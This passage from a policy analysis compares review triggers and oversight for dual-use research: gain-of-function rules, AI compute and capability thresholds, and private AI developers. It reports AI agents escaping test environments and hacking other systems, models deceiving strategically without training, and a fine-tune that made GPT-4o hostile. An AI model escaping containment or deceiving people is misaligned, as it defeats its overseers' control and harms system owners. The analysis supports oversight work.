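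The new text deals better with organisms designed from scratch than with harmless ones made dangerous. It names mirror organisms and covers proposals to make dangerous agents designed on a computer. But its definition still begins with "research with a biological agent", and a harmless microbe is not yet a biological agent. Read literally, the definition would not cover a plan to make such a microbe dangerous until the plan had succeeded. A sensible reviewer would probably reject that reading, but Epstein's proposed wording would have removed the doubt.

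### Mousepox and bird flu under each trigger

The mousepox and H5N1 experiments show how much these differences matter. The mousepox team produced its lethal virus by accident, while the two H5N1 teams, whose papers caused the dispute of 2011 and 2012, got the kind of result they were looking for. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The teams altered it until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

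The comparison assumes an American agency funded all the work. In reality, the mousepox research was Australian, so none of these policies would have applied to it.

| Trigger | Mousepox | H5N1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014: listed agent and listed effect | No, the virus is not on the list | Yes |
| 2016–17: expected product | No, it does not infect people | Very probably |
| 2024, Category 1 | Almost certainly not | Yes |
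| 2024, Category 2 | No, it does not infect people | Very probably |
| 2026: risk-based test | Arguable beforehand, probably yes once the mice died | Yes, and barred from funding |

The U.S. government's 2012 list included both forms of smallpox virus but not mousepox. The experiment produced at least two of the seven effects, since the virus became deadlier and overcame vaccination, but those effects counted only for listed agents. If mousepox had been listed, the team could have claimed an agricultural justification for overcoming vaccination, but not for making the virus deadlier, because that effect had no such exception.

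The product test misses mousepox for a different reason. The modified virus was never a threat to people, and the alarm was about smallpox. A test applied only to the organism in the laboratory cannot detect the danger of what other people might learn from it. Category 2 had the same limitation. Category 1 covered dangerous knowledge, but only from research on agents that met its criteria, and a mouse virus is very unlikely to have met them.

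The mousepox virus qualifies as a biological agent under the 2026 policy because it causes disease in animals. A committee assessing the original plan might have disagreed about whether it met the policy's other criteria. Jackson expected no serious illness, though the Fink committee later concluded that the increase in virulence was predictable. A careful reviewer might also have worried about the contraceptive, since a virus that spreads through wild mice and sterilizes them could have large effects on the environment.

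When mice from a resistant strain began to die in January 1998, the virus had become more harmful, and the word "achieves" would have applied. A reviewer would then have had to decide whether the result could seriously damage society. The reference to information hazards gives good grounds to say yes, because the result might also apply to smallpox. If so, the work should have stopped before anyone tried the virus on vaccinated mice, the experiment that produced the most alarming result.

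The H5N1 work is a much easier case. Epstein concludes that both the 2012 and 2014 policies would have covered it, although this is a weak test of the 2012 list because the government issued it during the dispute. The product test should have caught the work too, even though the original virus spread poorly among people, provided that reviewers accepted the ferrets as a guide to humans and expected the altered virus to stay deadly. The 2026 policy goes further by making research that "seeks" greater transmissibility in such a virus ineligible for funding if the consequences could be serious enough.

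Every trigger in the table probably catches an experiment that is meant to produce a dangerous result. Only the newest trigger has a good chance of catching an experiment that produces one by accident, and it applies most clearly after the result has appeared.

### Research done entirely by computer

None of these policies has required review of purely computational, or *in silico*, research in its own right. The U.S. government came closest in 2024, when it encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen, regardless of who funded them. The guidance was voluntary and included advice on whether to do the research at all and how to share the results.

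The 2026 policy does not repeat that advice, and its ban covers computational research only when an "entity of concern" takes part. A laboratory may therefore be free to build a model on its own but barred from using federal money to build the same model with a partner in a listed country, whatever the model can do. The policy gives the agencies that will monitor AI and biology no power to review or stop a project.

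A genome on a computer can't infect anyone, and turning it into an organism takes DNA, equipment and skill, so it makes sense to check at the point where a design becomes physical. In a letter that Nextgov reported on, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other technology leaders and scientists in asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA.

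The person who makes the organism may not be the one who designed the software. The policy covers researchers and institutions that take federal money, but anyone can get a model that one of them publishes. According to Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools in one survey of biological AI were fully open-source. Screening DNA orders may not catch every misuse either, because many screening systems check for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can design working sequences that look quite different.

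Safeguards inside a model can also fail. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Both projects were computational, so the 2026 policy would not have barred funding for either unless an entity of concern took part. MegaSyn, the drug-design program that generated nerve agents, falls even further outside the policy's scope, because nerve agents are chemicals and the policy covers only biological agents.

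### Training compute as a trigger

Outside biology, the simplest trigger for review of an AI project is the amount of computation, or "compute", used to train the model. A common estimate for a language model is 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, this is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about thirty times as many as GPT-3's. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

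Compute is a useful trigger for reviewing a project for side effects because it does not depend on what the developer intends. It is also fairly easy to estimate before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Anthropic has not published the training compute for Claude Mythos Preview, but a leading model of 2026 would almost certainly exceed the European threshold. The threshold would thus have flagged Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill grew out of better programming, but it would not have shown that hacking was the skill to worry about.

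A compute threshold works badly for small, specialized systems. Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on roughly nine trillion DNA base pairs. By the same formula, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this problem by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 exceeds the lower threshold about twentyfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

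Even a low threshold misses changes made to a finished model. Suppose a researcher trains a 100-billion-parameter model further on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. By the same estimate, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the European threshold. Yet 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o give hostile answers to unrelated questions. MegaSyn's danger also came from what it predicted and had little to do with its size.

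### Capability thresholds

The large developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in testing. These thresholds resemble the product test of 2016–17, except that testers can examine a product that already exists. The companies revise their frameworks often, but the 2025 versions show how the approach works and where the companies differ.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reached the "High" threshold if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm substantially more effective, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set "critical capability levels" in similar areas and added harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, had thresholds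 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automating AI research. It listed hacking for investigation but set no formal threshold for it.

A sudden gain in hacking ability could therefore have crossed a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic. Anthropic might still have noticed it, because the company tested its models for hacking anyway. Which capabilities a developer tests for may matter more than where it sets its formal thresholds.

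None of these thresholds depends on why a model acquired an ability, so they can catch a side effect as easily as an intended result if somebody has named the area in advance. They suit an unexpectedly large increase in a familiar danger, like the one in Mythos Preview. Like the 2012 list of 15 agents, they are much weaker against a danger that nobody has named.

Developers also need a rule for when to run the tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, by a margin comparable to a fourfold increase in compute after allowing for better methods. It also required one after six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. The second condition is valuable because many small changes can together make a model more dangerous, even if none of them would have prompted a test on its own.

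Even in a familiar area, the result depends heavily on the test. Many thresholds concern how much a model would help a particular kind of person. In their review, Chan and colleagues describe a study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. They also describe a randomized trial in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks, and access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly increase the number of tasks they completed. A developer could conclude that a model was over its threshold or well below it, depending on which kind of task the threshold referred to. Chan and colleagues' broader complaint is that developers and policymakers have not agreed which biological abilities are the most dangerous.

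### Grading research on deception by risk

Capability thresholds apply to a finished or nearly finished model, and they are little help in deciding which experiments should go ahead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes a scheme that grades the research itself in one field, AI that deceives people. The EU's AI Act bans certain deceptive systems from the market but exempts research on them, and the three researchers found no established rules for conducting that research safely.

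Their four Deception Research Levels are modeled on biosafety levels, which set a laboratory's precautions according to how dangerous its microbes are. Level 1 covers work such as a game that deceives players briefly and then tells them so. Level 2 covers longer deception in a contained setting or among people who have consented. At level 3, where the harm could be significant or lasting, researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deceptive system. Level 4 covers systems "designed or optimized" to evade detection or cause irreversible harm, and researchers must notify regulators and undergo outside security audits.

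Reviewers choose a level by scoring the project on five measures: how many basic ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it could affect and whether vulnerable people would suffer most. The highest score sets the level, so several low scores can't offset a high one. For example, a project that scores 1 on four measures and 4 on the fifth goes to level 4, even though its average is only 1.6.

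The researcher's motives do not affect the score. A game character that wins players' trust to make the story more interesting could use the same techniques to extract their personal details. Starace and colleagues would grade the project by what those techniques could do elsewhere. This is the right principle for side effects, although the phrase "designed or optimized" makes intention relevant again at the top level.

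They also recognize that deception can appear without anyone planning it. They cite tests in which five families of leading models deceived strategically without being trained to, and they warn that rules covering only systems designed to deceive would miss this danger. Yet their own scheme applies to research on deceptive algorithms, so someone must first recognize that a project belongs to that field. The scheme could catch an unexpected danger in a study of deception, such as a game character that manipulated players far more effectively than its designers had hoped. But a developer who trained a general-purpose model to negotiate well, and ended up with one that lied, would have had no reason to ask for a level.

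## Who reviews a proposal, and what power they have

Once a trigger has flagged a dangerous project, whether it goes ahead depends on who reviews it, what they know and whether they can refuse it. In American life science, the investigator, the university, the funder and an outside body now share the review, and almost all their power comes from control of federal money. The largest AI developers are funded by investors and customers, so their projects need different reviewers with different powers.

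### One proposal under the 2026 procedure

If a team at an American university applied today for federal money for a project like the Australian mouse contraceptive, the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 would set the steps for reviewing the proposal.

The principal investigator is the first reviewer. Before applying, she must decide whether her plan counts as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, potential DGOF research or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. She must consider biological risks and informational ones, including what other people could learn from the result. She also names the key people on the project, including foreign collaborators.

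If she thinks the project may qualify, she and her institutional review entity prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis before she applies. This committee needs at least five members who know enough life science to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to add members of the local community, but some existing committees have none. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which the Texas university approved in January under the earlier rules, forms the committee from the university's biosafety committee without its community members.

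The committee is in an awkward position. It starts this analysis only after the investigator has said "maybe", and it works with her on it even though it is also supposed to judge her plan.

The university must attest that it has evaluated every life-science proposal and that the investigator answered correctly, even when the answer is "no." A designated official, the institutional contact, certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. At a large university, this official could have hundreds of applications a year to certify, so the check may often be quick.

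The funder then reviews the attestations for every proposal it is considering, looking for risky projects that the applicants missed. When it finds potential DGOF research, it asks the investigator and her committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Waiting until this point spares applicants this paperwork if their proposals would have failed on scientific grounds anyway.

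The mitigation plan lists changes to the experiments that will keep the work from becoming DGOF research, along with safeguards such as restricted access to the laboratory and a warning to journals before the team submits a paper. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, stresses that no plan can authorize DGOF research. Under the policy's own stricter definition, the plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF research either. This is confusing, because agencies may fund potential DGOF research after review. The policy most likely means that the team must redesign the project until the serious risk is gone. Agencies will have to decide how much risk can remain.

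The last reviewer is the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. It should finish its review within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for urgent work in a declared emergency or on a matter critical to national security. Its members' fields include microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. AI is not listed, though the body can add fields. The body sends a recommendation to the funder, which makes the decision.

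How the mouse contraceptive proposal is reviewed depends almost entirely on the investigator's first answer. An investigator who expected as little trouble as Ron Jackson did could attest "no" in good faith, and the national body would then probably never read the plan unless the university or the funder disagreed.

### Audits and penalties

The review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but the policy sets no minimum. If the body audits the full 25%, a false "no" has a one in four chance of being audited, and an investigator who files one a year for four years has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of at least one being audited. If the body audits only 5%, the chance over four years falls to about 19%.

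The lower rate may be closer to what happens. If, for illustration, agencies considered 20,000 proposals a year and investigators answered "no" on nearly all of them, a 25% audit would send about 5,000 files to a panel that also has to review the risky projects. An audit also works much better against lies and careless answers than against honest mistakes, because the auditor reads the same plan as the investigator and knows no more than she did about how the experiment will turn out.

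Anyone who breaks the rules may lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Few academic biology laboratories could survive that long without federal grants. Agencies may also treat one person's violation as the employer's, which gives universities a strong reason to watch their staff.

Recipients must also confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The word comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from people who knowingly obtain its money by deception. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The policy's penalties aren't automatic, as CITI Program notes, so their effect will depend largely on how willing agencies are to use them.

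### The deadlines of October and November 2026

The agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, counting from 20 July. The policy gives conflicting deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days later on. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period.

By early December there was no public sign of the body's membership or of NIH's detailed guidance, though agencies may have made progress in private. The older suspension of potential DGOF research stays in force until both exist. NIH said in its July notice that projects already flagged would remain paused until it had set its own requirements.

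Some of those projects have been waiting for about a year and a half. In June 2025 NIH gave institutions until the end of the month to search their existing grants for dangerous work. The US agriculture department (USDA) stopped accepting applications for such research with due dates after 20 June 2025. For now, an investigator who flags her own project faces a delay of unknown length, while one who answers "no" can carry on. The new penalties discourage false answers, but they apply only if somebody finds the false answer.

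NIH has been rewriting its separate biosafety rules, which mainly concern accidents rather than misuse. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), open from August to 19 October, proposes extending the rules on genetic engineering to all biohazards and strengthening the biosafety committees. Universities may draw their dual-use reviewers from the same committees, as UNT Health does, so better committees could help with both accidents and misuse.

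### Moving review away from the funder

The 2014 policy also relied on committees at the institutions, which had until September 2015 to comply, according to NIH. Each committee decided whether a project was dual-use research of concern and then worked out a mitigation plan with the funding agency. In 2017 the health department added its own review group for potential pandemic pathogens, which saw only the proposals that the funding institutes sent it. The 2024 policy would have left the review of most projects to the institution and the funder, and sent projects in the pandemic-pathogen category to the funder's department.

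Under all of these arrangements, the funder or its parent department judged the danger of work that the funder had picked for its scientific promise. The funder's staff want the field to do well and may have spent months choosing the project, so even honest staff may give it the benefit of the doubt.

In January 2025, *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed an oversight authority separate from the funders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes two bills from March 2025 that would create an independent board to review and approve funding for high-risk life science research. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) calls it the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The administration also took up the idea of independent review, and NIH describes the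 2026 policy's reviews as "independent, top-down assessments".

One argument for leaving review with the funder is that its scientists understand the work and can change a project early, while they are still talking to the investigator. A distant panel may know less about the organism and could approve dangerous work or block harmless work. The 2026 system keeps some of the funder's expertise by having the funder check proposals first.

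The policy doesn't make clear how independent the new body will be. The funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the text does not exclude a funder's employees. The body also has no formal veto, whereas the 2025 bills would make funding depend on the board's approval. An agency would still find it awkward to overrule a body that reports publicly every year, especially since the agency must send its own reports on the same projects to the White House.

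The more useful change may be that outside reviewers can now find projects a funder has overlooked. The 2017 group depended on referrals, whereas the new body can audit negative attestations.

### Where the federal rules stop

The policy has limited reach beyond the projects that the government funds. A university with federal life-science funding must evaluate all its life-science research and report each year any DGOF or potential DGOF work funded by others. For institutions with no federal funding, equivalent oversight is only "strongly encouraged", though failure to provide it may count against them if they later apply for federal money.

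A company that never intends to apply can therefore ignore the procedure. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research would take further legislation, and has asked a group of agencies to explore what to do about private work.

Most large AI developers are in this position. A government contract for AI services would not make them subject to rules attached to life-science research funds. The policy would cover a developer with an NIH grant, just as it would a university with one, because its definition of a research institution includes companies. But it exempts most computational research, which would include nearly all of the developer's work.

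### Who can review a private AI developer

The people best placed to stop a project work inside the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee can overrule them. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. Internal reviewers can see a model before anyone else and halt its release without a court order. But they work for the company whose product they may have to delay, much as members of a university committee review their own colleagues. A funder oversees the university committee, while an AI company's reviewers may have no comparable overseer.

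Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview based on the company's own tests, so it was willing to act on unfavorable results. But outsiders had no say in that decision or in the earlier one to let staff use the model.

Government institutes are independent and increasingly skilled. But the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview, is not a regulator and can't block a release, and it depends on developers for access. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also worked mainly through voluntary agreements. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could give it less access next time, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

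Specialist organizations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models at developers' invitation. The developer usually decides which version they see and how long they have to test it. An audit required by law could fix some of this because the developer could not decline it, but it would still matter who chose and paid the auditor.

Several laws now give outsiders some claim on developers' information:

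| Law | Developers it reaches | Main duties | Review by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report serious incidents within 15 days; the larger firms must publish a safety framework | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
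| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California and New York | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose a systemic risk | Evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate models itself |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the top fine for a first violation in New York at $1 million, which is small for a company above the revenue threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market. Illinois was the first American state to require regular independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*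 (2026).

These laws suit a danger like the one in Mythos Preview, a very large model from a wealthy company, but they mostly don't cover small, specialized systems. Evo 2, the DNA model, falls below both the Californian and European compute thresholds, and someone who built another MegaSyn tomorrow would probably have no obligations under any of the four laws.

None of them requires permission to begin a research project. They are closer to a journal's review in biology than to a funder's, though they can apply much earlier than a journal's review does. One provision of California's law covers the period when a developer is using a model internally. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from that use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement,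 so a model could gain a dangerous skill and be announced between two summaries.

### The research exemption in Europe

The EU AI Act grants the strongest powers of the four, but it excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. The exemption protects ordinary science, since a university group shouldn't have to involve a regulator in every prototype.

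The same wording may also cover a large company testing its most capable unreleased model. This became a practical question in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the exemption means the law does not cover such testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month.

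The plain wording of the exemption supports the lawyers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into somebody's server is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and a test that was meant to stay in a simulation but got out fits that definition poorly.

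The Commission has a better argument in the Act's preamble, which states that models posing a systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even where a provider uses its own model internally. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it can't override a clear exemption in the articles. The Commission would also have an easier case if the escaped agent ran on a version of a model already on sale in Europe, because the provider would then have continuing duties for that model.

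If the lawyers are right, European law is weakest in the months between training and release, when a developer is most likely to discover an unplanned ability.

### What a funder of AI research can require

University researchers and small companies still need grants, and a funder can ask them to do things that no law requires. The best-studied example is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Most universities already had boards to protect people who take part in experiments, but those boards generally did not consider harm to society at large, so the Stanford group set up a review that would.

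The scheme worked with a grant programme at the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants wrote a statement of the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups within it and to the wider world, and said what they would do about each. The institute judged scientific merit as usual. A panel of academics from different fields then read the statements for the projects the institute wanted to support. The panel could approve a statement or go back to the researchers with questions and suggestions. The researchers got no money until they had completed the process.

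In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to revise their plans. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, dual use and unrepresentative data.

Bernstein and his colleagues then surveyed the researchers. All 26 who answered were willing to go through the process again, and 15 (58%) felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The 58% figure is uncertain because so few researchers answered (95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%). Bernstein's team had also designed the scheme, and the survey had no comparison group. Still, the results are good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review and often change something because of it. A one-year survey could not show whether those changes prevented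 any harm.

A panel like Stanford's might well have helped with MegaSyn, because a single outsider asking who might want poisonous molecules could have made its developers think about misuse. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals has had small-business grants from NIH, so a funder had the opportunity to ask. The panel would have been much less useful for catching a skill like Mythos Preview's, because the statement it reviews describes the project before anyone has trained the model.

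Funders could release money in stages. A grant might pay for a small model first, and for a larger one only after the researchers had tested the small one for abilities named in advance and reported anything odd. This requires no new law, and the funder keeps its leverage as long as it has money left to pay. But it would slow research and create some uncertainty for staff whose salaries depend on the next instalment.

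On paper, public funders have moved toward Stanford's approach. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American computer science, to make applicants address the ethical and social side of their work. The risks described in the Act include research that could "unintentionally" lead to significant harm.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that reviews without the power to refuse mainly produce documents. Writing about military uses of AI, they propose that funders make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards and that universities create committees with a veto. The committees would act only on grounds fixed beforehand, and researchers could appeal.

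They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which responsibility shrinks as it passes along a chain. If the chain has *n* people or bodies, and each coordinates with the rest with probability *α*, the enforceable share of responsibility is *αⁿ⁻¹*/*n*. Their default values, six actors and *α* = 0.95, give about 13%. A binding veto raises the share to 100%, but only because they built that assumption into the model. The equation therefore restates their argument and isn't evidence for it. Their worry is still reasonable, and the 2026 life-science procedure has a fairly long chain, made up of an investigator, committee, institutional contact, funder and advisory panel.

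The veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose would also come too late for some accidents, because it would cover the transfer and use of research but deliberately exclude inquiry and publication. Someone who trained a model that turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing toxins could still publish it, and the committee would then be ruling on a model that anyone could download. A grant condition can also cover publication, as long as the funder writes it in before the work starts.

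## What reviewers have found and what they have missed

Formal reviews in the life sciences have flagged very few projects or papers as dual-use research, and have stopped almost none. Either dangerous research is rare, or reviewers often fail to recognize it. The counts that journals and funders have released aren't enough to tell which is true. Other researchers have since gathered more evidence on the question by surveying biosafety staff, re-reading old files and running a language model over new papers.

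### The counts

In 2003 a group of mostly American journal editors agreed to look out for manuscripts whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Rappert gathered what some journals and funders, including the British medical charity Wellcome Trust, later reported about their reviews. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) summarizes what two teams found when they went through NIH's files.

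| What reviewers examined | Period | Flagged | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to American Society for Microbiology journals | After the 2003 agreement | 3 | Extra biosecurity review | Rappert |
| 74,000 biological submissions to Nature's publisher | 2005–2008 | 28 | None rejected for this reason | Rappert |
| Wellcome Trust grant proposals | To the end of 2006 | 3 | None judged to be of concern overall | Rappert |
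| Wellcome Trust grant applications | 2009 to early 2014 | 2 | Neither funded, on scientific grounds | Rappert |
| 3,444 progress summaries sent to NIH | 2009 | 2.9% | First screening only | Holtcamp |
| 734 registrations with NIH's biosafety committee | 2004–2008 | 1.6% | None confirmed on closer review | Holtcamp |

Nature's publisher flagged about one submission in 2,600, and the microbiology journals about one in 5,300. As far as Rappert could tell in 2014, no civilian review since 2003 had found that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits. The H5N1 bird flu papers came closest, but the US advisory board reversed its advice to withhold details. Rappert found the low numbers remarkable because American spending on biodefence research had risen by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of it funded the type of work that ought to raise concern.

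The rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because the reviewers were looking for different things. The 2.9% is for "dual-use potential", a broad category, while the 1.6% is for possible dual-use research of concern. The journals' figures come from editors and referees who were mainly judging the science.

### Rare or unrecognized?

If we ignore false alarms, the share of papers that reviewers flag equals the share that are dangerous multiplied by the fraction of dangerous papers they recognize. The figure from Nature's publisher fits equally well whether one paper in 2,600 is dangerous and editors catch them all, or one in 260 is dangerous and they catch a tenth.

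The best evidence that dangerous work is rare comes from the 734 NIH registrations, because reviewers read them specifically to look for such work. They set aside about a dozen, looked again, and concluded that nobody could readily use their data or products to harm the public. But 734 registrations are too few to rule out a low rate. Even if one project in 1,000 were dangerous, more than twice the rate that Nature's publisher reported, a batch of this size would contain none 48% of the time (0.999⁷³⁴).

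The evidence that reviewers miss things is more varied. David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH, and his colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. Only 7.7% of the journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, as Holtcamp reports, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

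Scientists themselves seem to worry more often than the formal counts suggest. In a 2007 survey by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents had changed their research because of fears about bioterrorism, for example by dropping a project or changing whom they worked with or what they told others. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who had worried about the subject were probably more likely to answer. But even if none of the others had changed anything, between 2% and 3% of all the scientists invited had. That is much higher than the journals' rates, though the two aren't directly comparable because one scientist may write dozens of papers.

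It also points to a more reassuring explanation for the low counts: some scientists deal with the danger before a reviewer sees it. In 2013 a team that had found a new type of botulinum toxin, for which there was no effective treatment, consulted several federal agencies. With the journal's agreement, the team left the genetic sequence out of its papers until someone developed an antitoxin.

One of Rappert's other explanations is that reviewers consider a single proposal or manuscript at a time. Science usually advances in small steps, so a defender of almost any paper can argue that earlier work had already revealed the dangerous part. The 2005 papers describing the genetic sequence and reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus followed a long series of funded and published studies. Reviewers could have asked years earlier whether that line of research was wise, but nobody had given them the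 job of reviewing it as a whole.

The mousepox scientists say that experiments they did after 2001 also indicated how to make viruses deadlier, and that hardly anyone noticed. If they are right, the short list of notorious experiments partly reflects which ones happened to get publicity, and is a poor guide to how many experiments have produced such findings.

Rappert also asks who does the judging. The American system relies on investigators to flag their own work, but surveys have repeatedly found that few scientists know much about dual-use risks. University biosafety committees may not do much better. Ron Atlas, a University of Louisville biologist who helped write the Fink report, told Holtcamp that they "don't think about dual use, just biosafety". Few investigators or committee members know what a would-be attacker wants or can do, and there have been too few biological attacks to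 learn from.

Reviewers who recognize a risk usually take the benefits of research for granted, however distant, but expect somebody to demonstrate the harm. This probably explains why reviews stop so few papers. Lack of awareness seems the likelier reason they flag so few, since an editor can flag a paper without having decided anything about it.

Better awareness would not be enough to catch every danger. In 1943 Arthur Galston, a botany student, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers read it and used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces later sprayed in Vietnam. Holtcamp thinks a dual-use review would probably not have flagged the thesis, since Galston had written nothing about military uses.

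Researchers could estimate how much reviewers miss by having two people screen the same files independently. For example, if one flags 30 projects, the other flags 20, and 10 are on both lists, the second reviewer has found a third of the first one's projects. If the second reviewer also found a third of all the dangerous projects, there are about 60, and both reviewers missed about 20 of them. The method assumes that the reviewers don't share blind spots, but two virologists may well share some. None of the counts in the table comes from this method.

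### Four projects in seven years

Reviewers may have missed the most in research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. By 2024, the US health department had reviewed four proposals to enhance such pathogens under its 2017 framework. According to Epstein, it approved two in 2018 after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, funded only the less dangerous parts of one submitted in 2019, and refused one in 2024. People who had helped write the policy were surprised that the department had reviewed so few proposals.

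In March and April 2024, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, asked American biosafety and biosecurity professionals whether their workplaces did research that "may generate" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes, 254 said no and 44 did not know. Several of the 63 could work at the same place, but Epstein thinks they probably represent many tens of institutions. He concludes that either the respondents thought the category was much broader than it is, or most of the research that belongs in it never reaches the department, and he finds neither explanation "very reassuring".

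Misunderstanding, or at least a mismatch of definitions, probably accounts for much of the gap. "May generate" is a looser test than the policy's "reasonably anticipated". At the time, the policy also still exempted vaccine and surveillance work, and the department reviewed only work it might fund. A biosafety officer could therefore have correctly answered "yes" about a project the department had no duty to review. The survey also counts people whose workplaces do any such research, whereas the department's figure counts new proposals.

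But there is also direct evidence that the department could have missed projects. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the department had given funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", so it could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. The best-known disputed example is NIH's decision that a coronavirus grant involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the review.

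A later audit, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), suggests another reason for the small number. At NIH's infectious-disease institute, an internal committee decides which proposals need the department's review. An investigator whose proposal needs it can go ahead with the review, change or remove the part that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. If the investigator removes the dangerous experiment at that stage, the proposal is not counted among the four. That would be a success for oversight, but GAO does not report how often it happens.

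The misunderstanding explanation is also only partly reassuring. If dozens of professionals believed, even mistakenly, that their institutions were doing this work, they should have told the funder. Either they did not, or officials at the funding agencies received their reports and decided that the projects did not qualify. In both cases, people well below the department's review group made the important decisions, and the public has no record of their reasons.

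The four outcomes also suggest that the bar for referral may have been too high. The department changed, cut or refused every project it saw, so it would probably have found something to improve in projects just below the threshold as well. Four cases is a small sample, though.

### Missing records

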